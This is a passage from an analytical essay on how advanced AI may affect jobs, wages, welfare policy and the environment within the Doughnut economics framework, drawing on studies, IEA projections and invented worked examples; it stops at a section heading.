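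Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who criticised an earlier version of the study, point out that vacancies in exposed jobs were already falling before ChatGPT. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes expensive borrowing a less likely explanation.

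France shows a similar pattern. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to a study by the Banque de France and HEC Paris reported in *IA générative* (Costa, 2026). But departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23 and 6 per cent respectively. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues), a summary of the same study, adds that total employment in firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that in other firms. People who have jobs are keeping them, which leaves fewer openings for newcomers.

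The Canadian evidence is weaker still. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI explains the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The agency's earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew between late 2022 and the end of 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette warn that the pandemic, trade tensions with the United States and rapid population changes make recent trends hard to interpret. The Bank of Canada, however, finds that the risk of unemployment has risen in exposed occupations since 2019, mainly because unemployed people take longer to find work there.

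So the problem today is a modest increase in the difficulty of entering work, and a government could address it with ordinary tools such as apprenticeships. None of this evidence shows what would happen if AI could do nearly everything.

### What economists expect if AI can do nearly all work

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) has the most useful model of that case. It divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine would need to do each one. As computers improve, machines take over tasks higher in the ranking.

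Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by pushing workers into the tasks that machines can't yet do. It also makes machines more profitable, so firms build more of them. Because every product needs both automated and human tasks, having more machines makes the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation moves faster, workers become so plentiful in the remaining tasks that they earn only as much as a machine would.

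The simulations cover four scenarios. The two that reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) use dates from AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that it was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise at about 2% a year, like output |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then the hard ones slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
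| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |

In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation cuts the wage by almost two thirds, from the roughly 1.40 units implied by their starting values to 0.50. Output meanwhile grows by 18 per cent a year in the baseline AGI scenario, doubling roughly every four years. The economy could easily support everyone, but almost all the income would go to the owners of machines.

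The speed of automation matters as much as its end point. If some tasks always remain for humans, Korinek and Suh's formula, with the same values, implies that long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, wage growth slows, and above 18 per cent wages collapse. Korinek and Suh also found that slowing automation could help workers a great deal, though the economy would give up a growing share of output. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek sensibly concludes that governments need policies they can adapt, since nobody knows which scenario is coming.

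In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, whose owners receive 10 per cent of output. Even with business-as-usual automation, wages then peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earned no more than machines. The fixed resource limits how many machines firms can usefully build, so automation eventually outpaces investment in them. A legal cap on energy or materials would probably have much the same effect. If so, a country that enforced the Doughnut's ecological ceiling would have to rely less on wages to keep people out of poverty, and should plan for that from the start.

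The model leaves out a lot. Its single typical household both works and owns all the machines, so the collapse in wages doesn't make anyone poor. It also assumes that the owners of machines always spend or invest what they earn, and that everyone finds work at the going wage, whereas real firms might not hire people at a legal minimum wage.

Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues (2024), in *The recessionary pressures of generative AI*, doubt that last assumption. They expect that if AI replaces enough workers, households will buy less, firms will sell less and invest less, and more people will lose their jobs. They believe this happens beyond some threshold, which they illustrate with a stylised graph but don't estimate. Both theories still imply that people without wages need money from another source, whether output soars or slumps.

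### Would the Doughnut register the losses?

A government that used the global version of the Doughnut could easily miss a wave of job losses. Three of Fanning and Raworth's indicators are relevant. The first is societal poverty, with the poverty line set at $15 a day or half the country's median income, whichever is higher. The second is the share of young people, usually those aged 15 to 24, who are not in work, education or training. The third is the share of income that goes to the richest tenth, and a whole country either passes or fails on this measure.

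An invented country has 10 million people. Half of them are workers over 25, and each worker supports one other person. The median income is $60 a day per person, so the poverty line is $30. AI then replaces 5 per cent of the workers, who had been supporting their households on $70 a day per person. Output stays the same, and the lost wages become profits for people in the richest tenth. The table shows what happens if the jobless households get nothing, and if the government taxes the profits to give them $40 a day per person.

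| | Before | No support | With support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers over 25 who have lost their jobs | 0 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Median income per person per day | $60 | $58 | $58 |
| Poverty line | $30 | $29 | $29 |
| People below the poverty line | 10% | 14% | 9% |
| People below the old line of $30 | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Young people outside work and education | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Richest tenth's share of income | 30% | 34.7% | 32% |

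The jobless households used to be above the median and are now below it, so the median falls to the income of a household that was just below the old one. The poverty line falls with it, and the 1 per cent of people in this country who live on between $29 and $30 a day stop counting as poor, although their incomes haven't changed.

With support, measured poverty therefore falls from 10 to 9 per cent, even though half a million people lost over two fifths of their income and nobody below the poverty line gained anything. The indicator for young people doesn't change because all the lost jobs belonged to older workers. Only the richest tenth's share gives any sign of this, and it affects the country's score only if it crosses the threshold.

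A larger shock could have a worse effect. If everybody's income fell by almost two thirds, as wages do in Korinek and Suh's model, the median would drop to about $21 a day per person and the poverty line to its floor of $15. A family whose income had fallen from $45 to $16 a day per person would not count as poor.

A government could easily correct these faults in a national Doughnut by adding a second poverty line, fixed at its level before automation and adjusted only for prices, and the employment rate of people aged 25 to 64. The 2018 comparison of about 150 countries already included a threshold for employment. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) shows a hypothetical AI scenario on the Doughnut in which employment, equality and social cohesion get worse while health and education improve. That is a fair picture of the trade-off,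 but a government would need indicators that can detect it.

It would also need them sooner. The results Fanning and Raworth published in 2025 end in 2022, and in the aggressive AGI scenario wages collapse after about three years. Monthly payroll records like ADP's would be far more useful than annual surveys.

It is unclear whether a person with a decent income and no job falls short of the Doughnut's social foundation, and better data would not settle this. The Doughnut puts "income and work" in one dimension. Its indicator for young people counts being outside work and education as a shortfall whatever their income, while for everyone over 24 only money counts. The difference hardly matters as long as nearly everyone gets money by working, but a country with little paid work would have to decide whether it owes people jobs or only incomes.

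### Raworth's answer in 2017

Raworth took automation seriously before most economists did. *Doughnut Economics* makes two main proposals for it, both based on her idea that an economy should spread wealth as it creates it.

Raworth's first proposal is to change what governments tax. According to Shortform, a company that summarises books, she objects that employers pay payroll taxes on workers but can write off the cost of robots, and her remedy is a tax on automation. The book itself proposes taxing the use of non-renewable resources and lowering taxes on labour.

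Suppose a worker costs a firm £30,000 a year and a machine that does the same work costs £33,000. A payroll tax of 15 per cent raises the cost of the worker to £34,500, so the firm buys the machine, even though the worker costs less before tax. Without the payroll tax, the firm would keep the worker.

The write-off matters less than Raworth suggests, because firms can generally deduct wages from their taxable profits too. The approach also works only while people and machines cost about the same. If the machine's price falls to £10,000, the firm will buy it even with no payroll tax. A resource tax would do little to change that, unless the machine used a lot of energy or material for each worker it replaced. The tax shift is a good idea for today's labour market, but it would be almost irrelevant in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

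Her other proposal, to give the public a share of the rewards from technology that grew out of public research, holds up much better. Shortform reports that she would have companies pay royalties for citizens to share, but objects that almost every company uses the internet, which began as a US government project, so her logic would give the state a claim on all of them. Such a broad claim makes it hard to calculate what a particular company owes. It is less of a problem if the aim is for everyone to own part of the economy, because that aim requires a broad claim.

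The book's model for such a payment is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2015 it paid a little over $2,000, or less than $6 a day. That is a useful supplement to a wage, but less than a fifth of the $30-a-day poverty line in the invented country above. A fund would need to be many times larger to replace wages.

The fund would also need to be set up early. People can buy shares, or vote for a government that buys them, while they still earn wages and taxes on those wages still raise money. After wages collapse, shares would cost far more and the public would have less money to buy them. Raworth doesn't give a date or size for the fund. That is understandable in a book from 2017, but it leaves out the hardest part of the plan.

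Raworth also wanted to train people for work that needs creativity, empathy and human contact, which she thought they did far better than robots, but that advice is less convincing now.

### AI also threatens satisfying jobs

Many people have hoped that machines would take the dull jobs and leave the interesting ones. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with 417 occupations. They used a survey of American workers to score each occupation, averaging the share who were satisfied with their job and the share who thought it made the world a better place. They then compared these scores with two estimates of each occupation's exposure to automation, one from 2013 and one from 2023.

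| | 2013 estimate | 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in satisfaction and meaning between a fully exposed occupation and an unexposed one | −17 points | +5 points |
| Share of the variation that exposure explains | 27% | 1% |

In 2013, the jobs that machines threatened were clearly less satisfying than other jobs. Ten years later, that pattern had gone. AI now seems to threaten enjoyable jobs, including teaching and therapy, about as much as tedious ones. O'Neill and colleagues write that the pattern weakens or even reverses, but the later relationship explains only 1 per cent of the variation, which is too weak to count as a reversal.

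The older estimate is the probability that computers could take over an occupation, while the newer one is the share of its tasks that a person could do in half the time with AI. That speedup might make a teacher's job better instead of abolishing it. The survey of workers dates from 2013 to 2015, so it can't show whether AI has already changed how satisfying these jobs are.

O'Neill and colleagues propose that society should use AI for the tasks people dislike and leave them the ones they enjoy. Korinek and Suh offer some economic support for this with a model in which a country can keep wages growing, even when machines could do everything, by reserving enough jobs for people, as it might with judges and priests. But someone would have to stop firms from replacing workers such as illustrators and translators when they had a strong reason to do so. Customers would also have to pay more for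 human work, and foreign competitors might not follow the same rule.

### Four proposals and their trials

O'Neill and colleagues list four remedies from post-growth economics for people who lose their work anyway: shorter working hours, a job guarantee, a universal basic income and universal public services. Researchers have tested versions of each, though never in an economy with little paid work.

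**Shorter hours.** In the largest recent trial, 141 organisations in six countries gave staff a four-day week, or something close to it, for six months without cutting their pay. *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,896 of their employees with 285 people at 12 companies that made no change. Those with shorter weeks became less burnt out and more satisfied with their jobs. The organisations had volunteered, so they were probably those best able to cope with shorter hours.

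More importantly, this trial didn't test whether shorter hours create jobs. The organisations reorganised their work so that the same staff could do it in less time, which is good for the staff but leaves no extra work for unemployed people. France cut its legal working week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, and most workers kept the same monthly pay. *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (Crépon and Kramarz, 2002) found that the affected workers became more likely to lose their jobs. Sharing out work would also do little for people's incomes if hourly wages were collapsing.

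**A job guarantee.** In 2020 the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered a paid job to every long-term unemployed resident. Kasy and Lehner (2023), in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly divided 62 of these residents into a group that started in October and a group that started four months later. By February, the first group had higher incomes, more security, more structure in their day, more social contact and a stronger sense of being valued than the second. Their physical health was no different. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, and there was no sign that other residents lost jobs as a result.

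This is encouraging evidence for O'Neill and colleagues, who prefer guaranteed jobs to a basic income because they fear that money alone would leave a "meaning vacuum". They would use the gains from AI to pay for work in areas such as mental health support, education and restoring nature. But the trial involved only 62 people in one small town. The invented country above would need 250,000 jobs, and somebody would have to organise and supervise them.

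**Basic income.** An American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' other income fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the comparison group, so they were still far better off overall.

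The 2-point fall is somewhat reassuring for people who fear that free money makes everyone stop working, though it is not negligible. The effect on willingness to work doesn't matter for people whose jobs have disappeared. They need to be able to live well on the money without a job, but most people in this trial could combine it with wages.

**Universal services.** Nobody has run a trial of free housing, transport, health care and education as a package. The best evidence on a single service comes from Oregon, which held a lottery in 2008 for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) compared 6,387 adults who were selected in the lottery with 5,842 who weren't. After about two years, coverage had reduced the rate of depression by 9 percentage points and almost eliminated ruinous medical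 bills, but had made no significant difference to blood pressure or cholesterol.

That is a strong result for security and a weaker one for health. Services also keep their value if prices rise, an advantage that a trial can't show. If rents went up, a family on a fixed basic income might lose its home, but a family with a guaranteed home wouldn't. In the Doughnut, the benefits of services would appear under health or housing but not in the poverty indicator, which counts income. A country that replaced lost wages with free services could therefore look worse on that indicator than one that sent out cheques.

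### Why the trials may not predict the outcome

All of these trials took place in economies where most people worked. A payment to everyone would change rents, wages and taxes, which a payment to 1,000 people doesn't do. The American recipients knew their money would stop after three years, so they had a good reason to stay in work. The money came from an outside funder, so nobody had to vote for higher taxes.

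The social effects could differ even more. Unemployment is humiliating partly because other people have jobs, and it might hurt less if hardly anyone had one. O'Neill and colleagues point to retired people, who often find purpose in care, learning and their communities. The comparison is encouraging, but retired people have a career behind them and a pension they feel they earned. A 22-year-old who has never been able to start a career has neither, and so far people that age seem to be the ones losing out.

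A guaranteed job could also lose some of its value. The participants in Gramatneusiedl did work that their town wanted done. If a machine could do the same work better, they might come to see the job as a way of keeping them busy, and might then no longer feel valued.

These doubts are a reason to run longer trials of the proposals, covering whole towns and regions and including young people who have never had a job. They don't give a reason to prefer any one of the four.

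### How much work does a good life require?

There may be more useful work left than the AGI scenarios suggest, at least at first. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (McElroy and O'Neill, 2025) uses Britain as a test case. It lists the goods and services people need, then uses input–output tables to trace all the paid labour that goes into them, including labour abroad.

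| What people consume | Working week required |
|---|---|
| Bare necessities | 26 hours |
| The minimum that British people consider acceptable | 53 hours |
| Britain's actual consumption | 65 hours |

Britain can consume 65 hours' worth of labour a week without working that long because people in other countries do much of the work. If everyone in the world is to have the acceptable minimum, no country can rely on others in this way. With today's methods, a good life for all would therefore take more work than most people do now.

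Post-growth writers often hope for shorter working hours, but McElroy and O'Neill's results suggest that cutting consumption to a decent minimum wouldn't deliver them. Much better technology could shorten the working week. If machines did half of the 53 hours, people could have the same standard of living while working about 26 hours a week. So although automation threatens the social foundation, it is also a way to reach it, provided that the people whose hours it saves still get a share of what the machines produce.

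The figures describe today's farms, factories and hospitals, so they can't be used to estimate how much labour would remain after AGI. But they do show that a job guarantee would have useful work to offer for some time.

### Which of these ideas belong to the Doughnut?

Very few of these policies originated with doughnut economics. Trade unions campaigned for shorter hours long before it existed. Milton Friedman, who did not support post-growth economics, proposed a negative income tax, which is closely related to basic income. Social democrats built universal services to share the benefits of growth. Even Raworth's idea that citizens should own part of the country's capital resembles an older proposal by the economist James Meade, who wanted the state to invest in companies and pay everyone a social dividend.

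A government could therefore adopt the whole list without using the Doughnut. The model adds two conditions. The first is that every essential need must be met, so a basic income that left people without housing or a political voice wouldn't be enough. The second is that support can't be paid for in a way that pushes the country further past its ecological limits. The second condition is more distinctive, and it makes support harder to fund.

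### How would the state pay?

Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so automation would reduce their income just as more people needed help. In an invented example, a country has a GDP of £1,000 billion and taxes wages at 40 per cent and income from capital at 20 per cent. Machines then take over all work.

| £ billion a year | Before | Full automation, same GDP | Full automation, GDP doubled |
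|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Tax revenue at the old rates | 320 | 200 | 400 |
| Tax rate on capital that would keep public services going | 20%, plus the tax on wages | 32% | 16% |
| Tax rate on capital that would also replace take-home pay | – | 68% | 34% |

Before automation, workers took home £360 billion after tax. To replace that income and keep spending £320 billion on services, the government needs £680 billion, which is 68 per cent of all income from capital if GDP hasn't grown. The owners would still keep £320 billion, as much as they did before, so no one would be poorer.

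So a country could in principle support everyone without any growth. In practice, owners would resist a tax rate of 68 per cent much more than one of 34 per cent, and they could move their profits abroad. They would also have less reason to build machines. Growth would make an agreement far easier to reach, because if GDP doubled, the government could replace every wage and still leave the owners with four times what they had before.

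Other sources of money would help but would not be enough. Occhipinti and colleagues suggest an automation tax, which would discourage firms from replacing too many people and pay for retraining or welfare. These aims conflict, since a tax that succeeds in discouraging automation raises little money. Governments would also struggle to define what they were taxing, because almost any software replaces some human work.

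Raworth's tax on resources has a similar weakness, because it raises less when firms learn to use less. The government could instead cap the use of energy and materials and sell permits. In Korinek and Suh's model, the owners of the fixed resource receive 10 per cent of output. If the permits were worth the same share, they would raise £100 billion in the invented country, less than a third of what its public services cost.

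Public ownership could do more. A government that owned 68 per cent of the country's capital would receive the £680 billion as dividends, without taxing profits. But it would have to buy or build that capital, which would take decades at any ordinary rate of saving, whereas Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios allow between 3 and 20 years.

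## Would advanced AI push economies further past ecological limits?

AI affects the pressure on the Doughnut's ecological ceiling in three ways. The data centres that run it use electricity, water and materials. People can use AI to save resources elsewhere. AI can also make the economy grow, and growth has usually increased the pressure on the planet. If AI learned to do most human work, that growth could matter far more than today's data centres, but it is much harder to predict.

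### What data centres use

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That covers email, banking and video streaming as well as AI. World consumption was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres used 1.7 per cent of it.

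In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The IEA expects world electricity consumption to reach 33,600 terawatt-hours by 2030 (Down To Earth, *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*). Data centres would then use 3 per cent of the world's electricity and account for about a tenth of the growth in demand since 2025.

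Data centres' carbon dioxide emissions should rise by 70 per cent by 2030, more slowly than their electricity use, because power stations are getting cleaner. The IEA expects these emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. That is about 2 per cent of emissions from electricity, and a little under 1 per cent of the roughly 38 billion tonnes the world now emits from fossil fuels each year. Data centres alone therefore won't determine whether the world meets its carbon limits, but their emissions would double over a decade in which the world's emissions fall by 45 per cent in the UN's most ambitious remaining scenario.

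These projections are uncertain because efficiency gains reduce AI's energy use while more demanding tasks and new data centers increase it. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But making videos, reasoning through hard problems or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Running constantly at full capacity, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year, though developers probably won't finish all of them.

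The data on water are weaker. A widely quoted estimate of half a litre for every 10 to 50 responses describes GPT-3, a model from 2020, so it is a poor guide to current systems. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) cites a projection that AI will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 cubic kilometres of water a year by 2027. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the 4,000 cubic kilometres that O'Neill and colleagues used as the global limit in 2018, and some of the water flows back to rivers. Local effects can be much more serious, because companies often build data centres in places that are already short of water.

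The best figures on AI's material impact are for waste. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) cites an estimate that AI will add 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste by 2030. The world threw away 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022 alone. Many studies attribute 30 to 50 per cent of AI's life-cycle emissions to making the hardware and buildings, so estimates based only on electricity miss a large part of the total. Chip factories also produce hazardous waste, which adds to chemical pollution.

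Better estimates of AI's environmental impact would require companies to disclose more. Luna Carmeno and colleagues cite an analysis of the leading language models which found that 84 per cent of use involved models with no environmental disclosure.

### What AI could save

AI's potential environmental benefits come from how people use it. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3 per cent of the energy that the world's consumers use. That equals about 3,600 terawatt-hours, more than three times what data centres are likely to use in 2030. This is an estimate of potential savings, and it assumes that companies overcome obstacles such as poor data and a lack of digital skills.

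Most researchers share this optimism. Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that 82 per cent judged them positive and only 8 per cent negative. But the result depends heavily on what the studies examined:

| What the study examined | Share of studies | Judged AI's effect positive |
|---|---|---|
| Making and running AI | 31% | 69% |
| A particular use of AI, such as a smart power grid | 58% | 92% |
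| Wider changes in behaviour and the economy | 11% | 53% |

Many studies of particular uses test tools designed to help the environment, so unsurprisingly, they usually find a benefit. Counting studies also can't show how large the effects are, since ten papers about efficient buildings could describe a smaller effect than one paper about oil. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found no study that explicitly assessed whether AI strengthens high-emission industries.

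Advanced AI might push economies further past ecological limits by making damaging activities cheaper. Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal in which Microsoft's AI was to help ExxonMobil produce an extra 50,000 barrels of oil a day. Burning that much oil releases roughly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly 5 per cent of the current emissions of the world's data centres. Some of the extra oil would have replaced oil from elsewhere, so the net increase in emissions would be smaller. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) lists deep-sea mining as another damaging activity that AI could make cheaper.

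### How savings disappear

The rebound effect can shrink an efficiency saving. In an invented example, a delivery company uses 100 units of fuel a year. AI plans better routes and cuts the fuel needed for each delivery by 20 per cent. The company then lowers its prices and attracts more customers, and the extra deliveries use some of the fuel it saved.

| Increase in deliveries | Fuel used | Share of the expected saving lost |
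|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0% |
| 10% | 88 | 40% |
| 25% | 100 | 100% |
| 40% | 112 | 160% |

If each delivery uses 20 per cent less fuel, a 25 per cent increase in deliveries cancels the saving. If better efficiency leads to even more deliveries, total fuel use rises. This is known as Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed it with coal in 1865. Luccioni and colleagues note that saving time can also cause a rebound in resource use, if people spend that time shopping or travelling.

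AI's history shows how hard it is to measure rebound. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing in data centres grew by 550 per cent while their electricity use rose by only 6 per cent, to about 205 terawatt-hours, as Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. Greater efficiency probably helped keep electricity use down, but it probably also caused some of the growth in demand by making computing cheaper. Since 2018, however, electricity use has more than doubled.

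Wiesner and colleagues expect AI's electricity use to keep rising. People can watch only so many videos, they argue, but a reasoning model can keep improving its answers with more computing, so users will always want more. They also argue that data centres are close to the physical limits of efficiency. The best ones already use only about 10 per cent more electricity than their computers need, which leaves little to save on cooling. The argument about demand is convincing, but the one about efficiency is hard to reconcile with the tenfold annual gains that the IEA reports. Even if users always want more computing, somebody has to pay for it, and the IEA describes shortages of memory chips, grid connections and capital.

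Rebound in the rest of the economy could be larger. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how American energy use would change if commercial buildings, factories and transport companies fully adopted current AI. Commercial buildings would save about 64 terawatt-hours a year, because people don't need much more office space when it gets cheaper to run. But factories would use 366 more and transport 328 more, because lower costs would lead to more production and more journeys. The net increase would be about 630 terawatt-hours a year, over three times what American data centres used in 2023.

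Nobody has measured the rebound from AI in these sectors, so He and colleagues borrowed figures from older technologies and services, such as ride-hailing. In their model, a sector uses more energy if its elasticity, meaning how strongly demand responds to lower costs, is above roughly 0.8. They assumed elasticities of 1.5 to 2.5 for factories and transport and 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings, so their assumptions almost entirely determine whether energy use rises or falls in each sector. The study is most useful for showing what researchers should measure.

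Economists have good evidence of rebound from cars, heating and lighting, but very little from AI. This explains why *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls rebound one of the best-supported ways AI could harm the environment, even though Luna Carmeno and colleagues describe research on AI's wider effects as mostly conceptual.

### If the economy grew by 10 per cent a year

The IEA expects AI-driven growth to have a modest effect on energy demand. It modelled how much AI might raise productivity in each kind of task, and estimated that the resulting growth would raise world demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent. Most of the growth would come from rich countries' knowledge-based services, which need little extra energy.

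That is a reasonable estimate for AI that helps people with parts of their jobs, but it doesn't cover AGI. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, output grows by 18 per cent a year. The table applies the earlier formula for emissions intensity (emissions per unit of GDP) to growth rates like this, assuming that emissions have to fall by 7 per cent a year. The last column shows what would happen if intensity kept falling at 3.1 per cent a year, the world's average since the Paris Agreement.

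| GDP growth per year | GDP after 10 years (today = 1) | Fall in intensity needed per year | Emissions after 10 years at the current rate of progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 8.8% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 15.5% | 1.9 |
| 18% | 5.2 | 21.2% | 3.8 |

With growth of 10 per cent, intensity would have to fall five times as fast as it has since 2015. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because the size of the economy would overwhelm any gains in efficiency.

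An optimist can reply that past rates are a poor guide to an economy with AGI. If AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, it could speed up research on batteries, nuclear fusion and substitutes for cement and beef. Robots could build solar farms faster and more cheaply than people do. Fast growth could also help, because after ten years at 10 per cent a year, over 60 per cent of output would be additional to today's, and companies could use clean technology for all of that additional output from the start. Much of the growth might consist of medical research, software or entertainment. A very rich world with abundant clean power could also afford to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, which may be the only way to get back within the planetary boundary for carbon dioxide in a reasonable time.

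The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that renewable generation will rise by about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year until 2030. If electricity use grew by 10 per cent a year, demand would rise by 2,860 terawatt-hours in the first year. Renewables would have to expand almost three times as fast as projected to meet the new demand, before replacing any coal power. If electricity use grew only half as fast as GDP, at 5 per cent a year, they would still have to expand about 40 per cent faster than projected.

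O'Neill and colleagues doubt that more inventions would help much. They argue that the world already has the technology to stop burning fossil fuels, and that the obstacles are vested interests and political choices. Their argument is too strong, since cheaper technology makes the politics easier, and solar power has spread largely because its price collapsed. But even when AI can design a better power line in an afternoon, getting permission to build it can still take years.

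Timing therefore matters a great deal. If growth reached 10 per cent a year five years before clean energy caught up, annual emissions would rise 38 per cent over those five years, and much of the extra carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries. Someone who is optimistic about the long run could still want to limit growth until clean energy catches up.

Clean energy also wouldn't solve the other ecological problems in the Doughnut. To halve material use in 25 years with GDP growing by 10 per cent a year, materials per unit of GDP would have to fall by 11.6 per cent a year, to less than a twentieth of today's level. Cheap energy could make that even harder by making mining and construction cheaper. AI may help more on farmland, for instance by showing farmers exactly where to put fertiliser. In O'Neill and colleagues' hypothetical scenario, AI reduces land conversion and nutrient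 pollution but worsens climate change and increases water use. The scenario isn't based on a model, but it shows why a single verdict on AI's environmental effects would be of little use to a government.

### Earth alignment and resource limits

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system do what people intend. In 2025 Owen Gaffney, Amy Luers and colleagues proposed an "Earth alignment principle", under which people should develop and use AI "to promote planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind" (as quoted by O'Neill and colleagues). *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (2026) explains why ordinary alignment isn't enough. An AI system that finds oil as its owner wishes is well aligned, but it makes climate change worse.

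The principle doesn't specify how much damage is too much, so O'Neill and colleagues suggest using the Doughnut's indicators. These would work for judging a country's use of AI as a whole, but they would be hard to apply to a single company or model. Nobody has worked out what share of a planetary boundary either should get, and a model's largest effects may come from what customers do with it.

Wiesner and colleagues propose more concrete measures. Governments could cap the energy that data centres use, tax AI for the environmental damage it causes, or give people and institutions "compute budgets" that limit how much computing they may use. They could also reserve the most demanding AI for purposes such as cancer research and climate modelling, and restrict its use for advertising, entertainment and holiday planning. O'Neill, who has led much of the research on national Doughnuts, is an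 author of Wiesner's paper, the review of 523 studies and the paper on economic alignment, so these three works aren't independent support for the same view.

A cap prevents rebound from raising total energy use. If data centres may use only 500 terawatt-hours, more efficient chips will let them do more with that energy but won't increase the total. However, a cap on data centres wouldn't limit the extra fuel that factories and lorries might burn because of AI, and it could block a use of AI that saves more energy than it takes. A declining cap on emissions from the whole economy would avoid both problems and fit the Doughnut better, since the Doughnut's ceiling limits total pressure on the planet, whatever its source. Separate limits on data centres make more sense where the problem is local, such as a shortage of water or grid capacity.

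A carbon tax would probably make AI cleaner without making it much smaller. Data centres emit about 175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, if the IEA's projected doubling starts from today's level. A tax of $100 a tonne would therefore cost their operators $17.5 billion a year. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, so they could easily pay, but the tax would give them a reason to choose wind or nuclear power over gas.

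Compute budgets would restrict AI more directly, but they count an hour of computing the same whether it runs on coal or solar power. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a version in which companies trade allowances for computing. Companies used fewer computations in simulations, as the scheme's incentives are designed to ensure, but simulations can't show whether real companies would find ways round those incentives. A tax on tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, would also ignore the source of energy. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) suggests starting such a tax only once AI causes transformative growth. That might protect useful early applications, but a government worried about the ecological ceiling would want the rules in place before that growth begins.

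### If data centres move abroad

Wiesner and colleagues don't discuss leakage, where a limit in one country moves pollution to another. AI is especially prone to leakage because a user in Paris can get an answer from a computer in Texas within seconds.

Suppose a country with clean electricity, at 0.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, caps its data centres' electricity use and prevents 5 terawatt-hours of use a year. Its emissions are then 500,000 tonnes a year lower than they would have been. If all the computing moves to a country that emits 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, emissions there rise by 2.5 million tonnes, a net global increase of 2 million tonnes. The cap lowers global emissions only if less than a fifth of the computing moves.

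A country with dirty electricity could get the opposite result, because its data centres might move somewhere cleaner. Some computing wouldn't move at all, since privacy laws keep certain data at home and other countries are short of grid capacity too. Governments could reduce leakage by taxing AI services on their emissions, wherever the computers are, but they would need disclosures that most companies don't make. An international agreement would be easier to reach than in most industries because a few countries host most of the world's data-centre capacity, though those countries are also competing to lead in AI.

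### Could a city use the Doughnut to judge a data centre?

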